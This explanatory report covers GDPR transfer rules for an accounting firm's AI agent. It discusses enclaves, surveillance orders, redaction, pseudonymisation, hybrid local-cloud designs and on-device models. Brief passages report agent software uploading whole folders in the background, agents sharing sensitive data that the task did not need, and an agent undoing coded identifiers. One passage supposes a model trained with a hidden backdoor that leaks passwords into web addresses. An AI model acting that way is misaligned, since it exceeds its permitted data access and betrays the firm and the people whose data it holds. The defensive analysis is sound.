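Confidential computing slows language models only slightly. Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested models on Nvidia's H100 with the protection on and off. The loss of speed was below 7 per cent for most typical requests and close to zero for large models, because the slowdown comes mainly from moving encrypted data between the processor and the graphics chip. Zhu's co-authors included staff of a company that sells confidential computing, but the explanation is plausible, since a large model spends most of its time calculating.

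Security is a bigger concern than speed. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects such as timing or patterns of memory use. Others exploit bugs in the software inside the enclave, which the enclave can't prevent because that software is supposed to have access to the data. A third kind requires physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated one such attack, TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. An attacker with such keys can make an unprotected machine pass attestation.

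Chip makers often exclude physical attacks from what their products are meant to resist, because they assume that data centres are well guarded. That assumption is reasonable for intruders, but less useful when the attacker is the provider that owns the data centre, acting under a secret government order.

### Does it satisfy Use Case 6?

The recommendations contain no use case on confidential computing, although a commenter had asked the board to add one. No regulator appears to have ruled on confidential computing for a hosted AI model.

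An exporter could argue that Use Case 6 doesn't apply, because it covers providers that need access to readable data, whereas here the program needs that access and the company running it doesn't have it. The board also left open the possibility that future technology might make access to readable data unnecessary. AWS similarly claims that it can't hand over data it can't reach. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design of AWS's Nitro System, which isolates customers' workloads from AWS staff, and found no mechanism that would let AWS employees read customers' content.

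A regulator could answer that the data are still readable on a machine the importer owns, in a country whose law is the problem. Use Case 1 requires the exporter or a trusted party in a suitable country to keep the keys, but an enclave needs a key to decrypt the invoice. The exporter also has to trust the chip maker, and Apple, Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. Nitro and Private Cloud Compute are each controlled by their own single company, which designs the hardware, writes the software and runs the servers.

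The exporter's argument seems strong enough to count the enclave as a supplementary measure if outsiders can inspect the code, the exporter's own software checks the attestation, and the enclave keeps no data after it answers. Otherwise, the exporter is relying mainly on the provider's assurance that the data stays confidential. Even when these conditions are met, a cautious exporter would treat the upload as a transfer and explain in its TIA why it expects the enclave to withstand an order, including one that lets the provider tamper with the hardware.

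Deleting all user data may conflict with AI companies' checks for misuse, such as those behind Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. A provider could run some of these checks inside the enclave and let only the results leave it. But if its employees can read flagged conversations, authorities with a warrant can obtain them too.

### An order to change the code

If an enclave deletes each request, a warrant for last month's files yields nothing. The authorities would have to demand that the provider change the software to copy future requests. A directive under Section 702 can require a provider to give "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection, but it is unclear whether this includes rewriting a security system. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would help it unlock an iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the government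 dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court decided the question.

Suppose a US court ordered the Lyon firm's provider to add a copying function. The new software would have a different fingerprint. If the firm's computer accepted only versions that an independent reviewer had approved, it would not send the next invoice, and the firm would notice that something had changed. But if the provider managed the list of approved versions, it could add the new fingerprint and the uploads would continue. A public log like Apple's makes this harder to do secretly, because the changed version has to appear where researchers can examine it. The researchers would still have to find the copying function, which a skilled programmer might disguise as an ordinary mistake.

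The enclave also protects only what happens on the server. The agent software on the office computer reads the files before encrypting them for the enclave, and the provider usually writes and updates that software. An order, or a setting like the one xAI used for Grok Build, could make the software send a second copy of all 6,200 files to an ordinary storage account. The enclave's fingerprint would stay the same, and every attestation check would still succeed.

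## Sending less, and running the model on the device

A background copy can contain only files that the agent software can open. If the Lyon accountant copies the 40 invoices and the March bank records into a new folder and confines the software to it, a hidden upload can't include the payroll, the merger papers or the customer database. The firm then sends 40 invoices and a bank statement instead of 6,200 files, whatever features the provider turns on from its server.

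The firm may have to do this even if it has a valid transfer route. The EDPB points out that the GDPR's rules on data protection by design and on security can require such measures even when an adequacy decision covers the importer or the data stay in the EEA.

### Restricting files and addresses

The operating system has to enforce the limit, because instructions to the model and settings in the agent software don't reliably prevent a background copy. The firm could run the agent from a separate user account on the office computer, with permission to read the new folder but no other client files. It could also run the agent in a virtual machine, which behaves like a second computer inside the first and holds only the files somebody puts there.

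The March bank statement lists the salaries the client paid as well as its payments to suppliers, so the accountant should export only the supplier payments. If the papers are in a Git repository, the accountant should copy the current files without the version history.

With a network allow-list, a firewall or proxy on the office network blocks every connection except those to addresses the firm has approved. If the firm had run ZCode and approved only the model's address, the list would have blocked the upload of the archives to Alibaba Cloud storage.

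An allow-list that lets an agent send an invoice to an address also lets it send a copy of the whole folder there. A cap on upload volume can help. In cereblab's test with the 12 GB repository, even a generous cap of 50 MB per session would have stopped about 99 per cent of Grok Build's background upload, though it would not have stopped the much smaller upload from the 47-file project.

Deciding in advance what an agent needs is harder. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes three difficulties. A request in everyday language doesn't specify which data it requires, information from one step stays in the model's context during later steps, and nobody knows at the start exactly which permissions the agent will need. The last difficulty arises at the seventeenth invoice, when the agent needs papers outside the new folder. The paper also mentions AirGapAgent, a design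 in which a separate program passes on only the data the task requires.

### How much agents share without need

Agents can't be relied on to limit the data they send. *AgentDAM* (2025) tested agents built on GPT, Llama and Claude models on simulated websites and found that they sometimes leaked sensitive information irrelevant to the task.

*ToolMinimize* (2026) examined the information agents send in calls to outside tools and found that over-sharing was nearly universal. Agents handling legal tasks shared the fewest sensitive items, an average of 2.75 per call, but even they included something unnecessary in every call. Health information made up 26.6 per cent of the sensitive items and appeared in travel, workplace and financial requests.

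The paper also tests ToolMinimize, a program that rewrites each call before it goes out. It reduced an exposure score from about 14 to 0.59, and the agents still completed every task. Privacy-Checker, a stricter tool, reached 0.47, but only 3 per cent of tasks succeeded, which shows that a filter can score very well on privacy while making the agent almost useless. The comparison somewhat favours ToolMinimize, because its own designers ran the test and the other tools have partly different aims.

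A filter on tool calls would help limit what the Lyon firm sends to the translation service, but not what it sends to the AI provider. If the model runs in Virginia, the sick note has already left France by the time the model writes a tool call. For a cloud agent, it matters more whether the agent opens the file at all. *PrivacySkills* (2026) tests whether agents avoid unnecessary access to personal data, not only what they leak afterwards.

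### What redaction misses

Before the agent reads the files, the firm can also redact personal details (delete them or black them out) or replace them with codes, such as S-017 for a supplier's name. Both methods depend on software to find the details.

Pattern rules are good at finding details with a fixed form, such as email addresses and phone numbers. Names have no fixed form, so most tools use a language model trained to recognise them from context. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares pattern rules alone, Microsoft's free tool Presidio, and two combinations of name recognition and pattern rules. It measures how much personal data each design finds and how many ordinary business terms each leaves unredacted. The second measure is needed because a tool that redacted every word would get a perfect score on the first.

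Automated redaction can both miss personal data and remove text that is not personal data. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) rechecked tutoring transcripts that a company had already redacted with a system based on Presidio. A language model and human reviewers found remaining personal details in 201 messages, including 159 names. A few of the other misses were ages and dates, which the original system had not been looking for. Of the 4,648 messages the company had redacted, 3,015 (about 65 per cent) had at least one redaction of something that was not personal data.

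Invoices are likely to cause similar trouble because they are full of numbers that could be dates, amounts, account numbers or phone numbers. If the software removes an amount by mistake, the agent can't match the invoice.

The more details the tool has to find, the more likely it is to miss one. Suppose each of the 40 invoices contains one person's name, and the tool has a 95 per cent chance of finding each name, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all 40 is 0.95^40, or about 13 per cent. At 99 per cent accuracy, it is about 67 per cent. One missed name is enough to make the upload a transfer, so the firm should still have a transfer route even if redaction reduces the harm.

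Removing names may also leave people identifiable. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave anonymised texts to a language model and measured how well it could work out who they were about. The texts were synthetic and based on American population statistics. Even the best anonymisation tools were far from perfect, especially when names or numbers were written in unusual ways or when other details identified the person. For example, a sick note without a name may still identify someone if it mentions a 58-year-old forklift driver and the client employs only one.

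The evidence on usefulness is more encouraging. *Redakto* (2026) tested a redaction tool on legal and medical texts and found that the redacted versions were about as useful as the originals. The result probably depends on the task. A model can summarise a court judgment without knowing the parties' names, but it can't match an invoice to a bank payment without some way to recognise the supplier. Replacing the supplier's name with a code solves this if the software uses the same code in every document. If the invoice says "Dupont Plomberie" and the bank statement says "DUPONT PLOMB SARL", the software may assign two codes, and the agent will miss the match.

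### When coded data satisfy the EDPB

If US law were again found inadequate, the firm would need a supplementary measure that actually protects the data from the authorities. The EDPB accepts pseudonymisation as one in Use Case 2 of its recommendations, under four conditions:

1. Nobody can attribute the data to a specific person, or single that person out in a larger group, without additional information.
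2. Only the exporter holds that information, and keeps it separately in the EEA. A trusted party may also keep it there, or in a country with essentially equivalent protection.
3. Safeguards prevent its disclosure or unauthorised use, and the exporter alone controls the means of reversing the codes.
4. The exporter has analysed the data thoroughly and established that the authorities can't identify anyone by comparing them with information they are likely to have.

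The Lyon firm could meet the second and third conditions by keeping the list of codes on a computer that the agent can't reach. The others are much harder to meet, because the firm would have to remove the address, the bank details, the tax number and any description of the work that points to one person, as well as the name. Even then, an authority with access to payment records might recognise a payment of €1,480 on a certain date, and the agent can't do the task without the amounts.

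The consumer organisation BEUC (2020) objected to the draft of Use Case 2 because people can often be re-identified from coded data, and asked the board to state that pseudonymisation alone isn't enough. The final conditions partly address this by requiring the exporter to test for re-identification. But few small firms could do this test, which involves guessing what a foreign intelligence agency already knows.

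Use Case 2 suits data that somebody has prepared for one purpose, such as a table of purchase totals by customer code. It is a poor fit for an agent with free access to a folder, because the agent may undo the coding, as it did for customer 4417. *EDPS v SRB* left partly open the separate question of whether coded data are personal data for the recipient.

### Letting a small model ask the questions

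In a hybrid system, a small model on the user's machine reads the files and a large cloud model helps only with the hard parts. The cloud provider sees the questions but not the files.

Seeam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PrivScope*, describe a system of this kind and test it on booking medical appointments. Suppose a user asks the agent to find a dentist. The system works like this:

1. **Drafting.** The agent software on the user's machine drafts a request to the cloud model. The draft may include the user's address, insurance number and calendar, as well as leftovers from earlier tasks.
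2. **Splitting.** PrivScope divides the draft into separate pieces of information and records where each came from. It moves exact identifiers, such as the insurance number, into a table that never leaves the machine.
3. **Filtering.** The small model decides which of the remaining pieces the cloud model needs. A piece stays on the machine if the small model is unsure or can't trace its source. Information from an earlier task also stays unless the user's request depends on it.
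4. **Generalising.** The software makes the remaining pieces as vague as the task allows. An address becomes a city or neighbourhood, and an exact date becomes a week. The designers worked out beforehand how vague each type of information could be before the answers stopped being useful.
5. **Asking.** The cloud model receives the shortened request and returns a list of dentists.
6. **Finishing.** The small model ranks the dentists by distance from the exact address, checks the calendar and fills in the booking form.

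The test used 100 invented booking tasks, three cloud models, and local models of 3 to 8 billion parameters running on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. PrivScope reduced the share of tracked profile information that leaked to the cloud from 17.7 per cent to zero, and an attacker's success at recovering the user's details from 64.3 to 23.1 per cent. The cloud model found suitable providers more reliably with PrivScope than with any of the other privacy tools, and with two of the three cloud models the agent completed nearly as many tasks as it did without protection. PrivScope added a few seconds per request and cost less in cloud use than having a model rewrite the request.

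These are good results for privacy, but an attacker who succeeds 23 per cent of the time would be a problem under Use Case 2. The system also handles only searches in which the cloud model suggests options and the user's machine picks one, which is a different kind of task from matching invoices. The researchers did not test attacks through hidden instructions.

The Lyon firm could still use the same idea. An ordinary program can match the first 16 invoices by amount and reference number without AI. The seventeenth invoice is for €1,840, but the payment is €1,480. The local model could query the cloud model for the usual causes of a difference between these two amounts. A good answer would be that someone swapped two digits, which always produces a difference divisible by nine (here €360), or that the supplier issued a credit note for €360. The local model could then search the folder for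 the credit note. The query contains no names or details of an identifiable person's affairs, so sending it would probably not be a transfer of personal data.

Questions can give away company secrets even when they contain no names. If the accountant's agent asks how to value a chain of bakeries before a merger, the provider can guess what the client is planning. *Ask Without Telling* (2026) presents PriCon, a system that tries to hide such plans. The local model replaces the task with a different one whose solution it can convert back into an answer to the original, and checks each exchange for clues before continuing. PriCon is designed for a provider that may keep and study every question but doesn't tamper with the answers.

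Other hybrids combine the two models word by word. In *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026), the cloud model sees only text that the user has approved, and sends back its probabilities for the next word. Software on the user's machine combines these with the probabilities from a local model that has read the private files, and picks the word. The paper defines its privacy goal as

I(X; T | V, Y, R) = 0

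where X is the private files, T is everything the cloud sees, V is the approved text, Y is the answer and R is the cloud's own random choices. The formula means that someone who already knows the approved text and the answer learns nothing more about the files from watching the exchange. The cloud can still learn whatever the answer reveals, so this protects a sick note only if the answer doesn't mention the illness.

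The direction in which the probabilities travel matters. *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026) studied systems in which the user's machine uploads the local model's probabilities to the cloud. These numbers can expose the private passages used to compute them, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the text. An exporter therefore can't treat an upload as harmless just because it contains numbers instead of words.

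### Why an on-device agent makes no transfer

If the whole agent runs on the firm's own machine, the firm discloses nothing to another controller or processor. The EDPB's second criterion isn't met, so there is no transfer and no need for the DPF, SCCs or a TIA. The work could continue even if the DPF were annulled. American prosecutors who wanted the files would have to ask the firm or the French authorities, because there would be no provider to approach.

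The same is true of a Chinese model. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, or parameters, for anyone to download. When the firm downloads Alibaba's Qwen, the weights travel from the download site to Lyon. The invoices don't travel to China, because the weights are a file of numbers and can't send data anywhere unless other software gives them a connection. If the firm used Qwen through Alibaba's own online service, it would be sending the invoices to Alibaba.

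As a middle option, the Lyon firm could rent a Chinese model from a French host. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* points out that any hosting company can run a model whose weights are public, so customers can choose a host for its privacy terms. The French host would be a processor, but there would be no transfer if nobody outside the EEA had access to the data.

A Chinese model running on a French computer can still have faults, including hidden ones. Someone could train a model to put any passwords it sees into a web address. The firm can't rule this out by inspecting the weights, but it can block the agent's access to the internet.

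The program around the model may also send data out, even if its maker describes it as local:

| Feature | What could leave | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Usage statistics | File names, such as "sick-note-Martin.pdf" | Turn them off and block the address |
| Crash reports | Parts of the computer's memory, including text from an open file | Turn them off, or review each report before sending it |
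| Web search | Search terms that include a supplier's name | Approve each search, or disable the feature |
| Outside tools | A whole invoice, for example for translation | Translate it with the local model |
| Cloud fallback | The whole conversation, if the task is too hard for the local model | Use software without this feature |
| Online backup | Logs and saved conversations | Exclude them from the backup |

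Any of these can be a transfer if the data are personal and the recipient is in a third country. The simplest protection is to cut the network connection while the agent works. The firm would lose little, because matching 40 invoices doesn't require the internet, and it could unplug the cable to check that everything still works.

### What still applies on the firm's own server

Several employees can share a model that runs on a server in the office. Chapter V applies only if the firm gives a company outside the EEA, such as a maintenance company in India, access to the files.

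The rest of the GDPR, including data minimisation, still applies. The firm has to secure the server, which may hold transcripts of everything the agent has read. It also has to decide how long to keep those transcripts, and include them when an employee asks for a copy of their data. A cloud provider would handle some of this work, and a 12-person firm may do it less well. If nobody installs security updates, payroll data on the office server could be at greater risk from criminals than it would have been from American intelligence agencies if stored in Virginia.

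A shared server can also give people access they didn't have before. An intern who isn't allowed to open the payroll folder could ask the agent what the partners earn. The agent should therefore have only the permissions of the person using it.

### How much memory a model needs

A model's size and precision largely determine whether it fits on a laptop. A model with 30 billion parameters normally stores each one in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, for a total of 60 GB. Compression to 4 bits, called quantisation, reduces this to

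30 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 15 GB

at some cost in quality. Real files are slightly larger than this formula suggests. According to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 15 GB at 4 bits, where the formula gives 13.5 GB. Google's Gemma 4 12B needs about 6.7 GB, which Towards AI's *Open Models Find Their Role as Agent Token Bills Rise* considers small enough for a laptop with 16 GB.

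The model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text it is reading. A hypothetical model with 48 layers might store 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 2 bytes each. It would need 48 × 2,048 × 2 = 196,608 bytes, or about 0.2 MB, per token. If the 40 invoices come to 40,000 tokens, they take up about 8 GB, and the total rises to 23 GB. That fits on a laptop with 32 GB, but leaves little room for other programs. An agent that reads the invoices one at a time and clears its working memory after each one needs much less.

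Larger models can fit if they are compressed more. Hugging Face describes a version of the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Flash that takes up 80.8 GB, an average of about 2.3 bits per parameter, and runs on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. The benchmark score usually given for this model comes from the uncompressed version, so the laptop version may do worse.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster but no smaller. Qwen4 35B A3B uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, but it still needs about 17.5 GB at 4 bits. *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, a comparison by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks it joint first among small models with public weights and lists its speed as 230 tokens a second on hosted hardware.

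### Laptop models against cloud models

The best cloud models are still far ahead of small models on difficult work. Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, scores 20 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, including several of agents (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*). Inkling 2 Mini, a newer small model from the American company Thinking Machines, also scores 20. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 57 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra*), and OpenAI has since released a stronger version.

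The small model is also slow. Qwen3.8 27B took an average of 28.8 minutes per task on the index, because it writes a lot of text while reasoning. Without reasoning, it took 13.3 minutes, but its score fell to 10. Both times were measured on data-centre hardware, so a laptop would probably take longer.

AA-Briefcase is the test closest to the Lyon folder. In it, agents work through thousands of files from simulated business projects and produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with 1,811 points. None of the models in the top 15 entries would fit on an ordinary laptop.

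A company with a larger server can run stronger models. In September 2026, GLM-5.3 Flash, a model with public weights, scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index, which then used an earlier set of tests. The best cloud models scored 53. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36. It has 1.7 trillion parameters, so even at 4 bits per parameter it would need about 850 GB of memory, far more than a 12-person accounting firm is likely to buy.

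Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable, which explains some of the enthusiasm for small models. Willison (2026) called Qwen3.8 27B "truly astonishing" in August, when it scored 52, one point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model scores 20 on the current, harder tests. It had apparently caught up on the older tasks but not on the long agent tasks that now count for more in the index.

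### Is a small model good enough for the office?

Supporters of local models argue that most office work doesn't need the strongest model available. In *Local Models Within Reach*, Suiche considers local models the better choice for many uses of agents. In *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses*, Raschka ran them in coding agents and got about 40 tokens a second on a Mac, which he found "totally usable for everyday work". Claude Code used about twice as many tokens as Codex, so the choice of software mattered too. At 40 tokens a second, the Lyon agent would need about 17 minutes to write 1,000 tokens for each of the 40 invoices, plus the time to read them.

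Small models are also improving quickly. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that compact Qwen models, even without reasoning, matched the scores leading reasoning models had reached less than a year earlier. A firm that was satisfied with a cloud agent in 2025 might therefore be satisfied with a local one now.

Benchmarks like AA-Briefcase may exaggerate the practical gap, because their tasks are unusually hard. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that when the test came out, even the best cloud model met all the criteria on only 3 per cent of the tasks. Matching invoices is much easier than a multi-week consulting project, and the accountant can check the result against the bank statement.

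The opposing argument is that employees will work around an approved tool that disappoints them. If the local agent takes half an hour and gets three invoices wrong, and a private subscription does the job in five minutes, some accountants will use the subscription. The files then go to the United States under consumer terms. The firm would have been better off with an approved cloud agent that could see only the 40 invoices.

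This argument is weak for routine matching and stronger for tasks such as checking a merger agreement for tax risks, where a better model can find problems that a small one misses. But merger papers are also the files the firm most needs to keep control of, so staff most want a cloud model for some of the same files that the firm most wants to keep out of the cloud.

Before deciding, the firm can unplug the network cable and test the local agent on the February invoices, which the accountant has already matched by hand. If the agent matches 38 of 40 and correctly flags the other two for review, the firm has little reason to send the March invoices to Virginia. If it mismatches five without flagging them, the accountant will soon stop using it.
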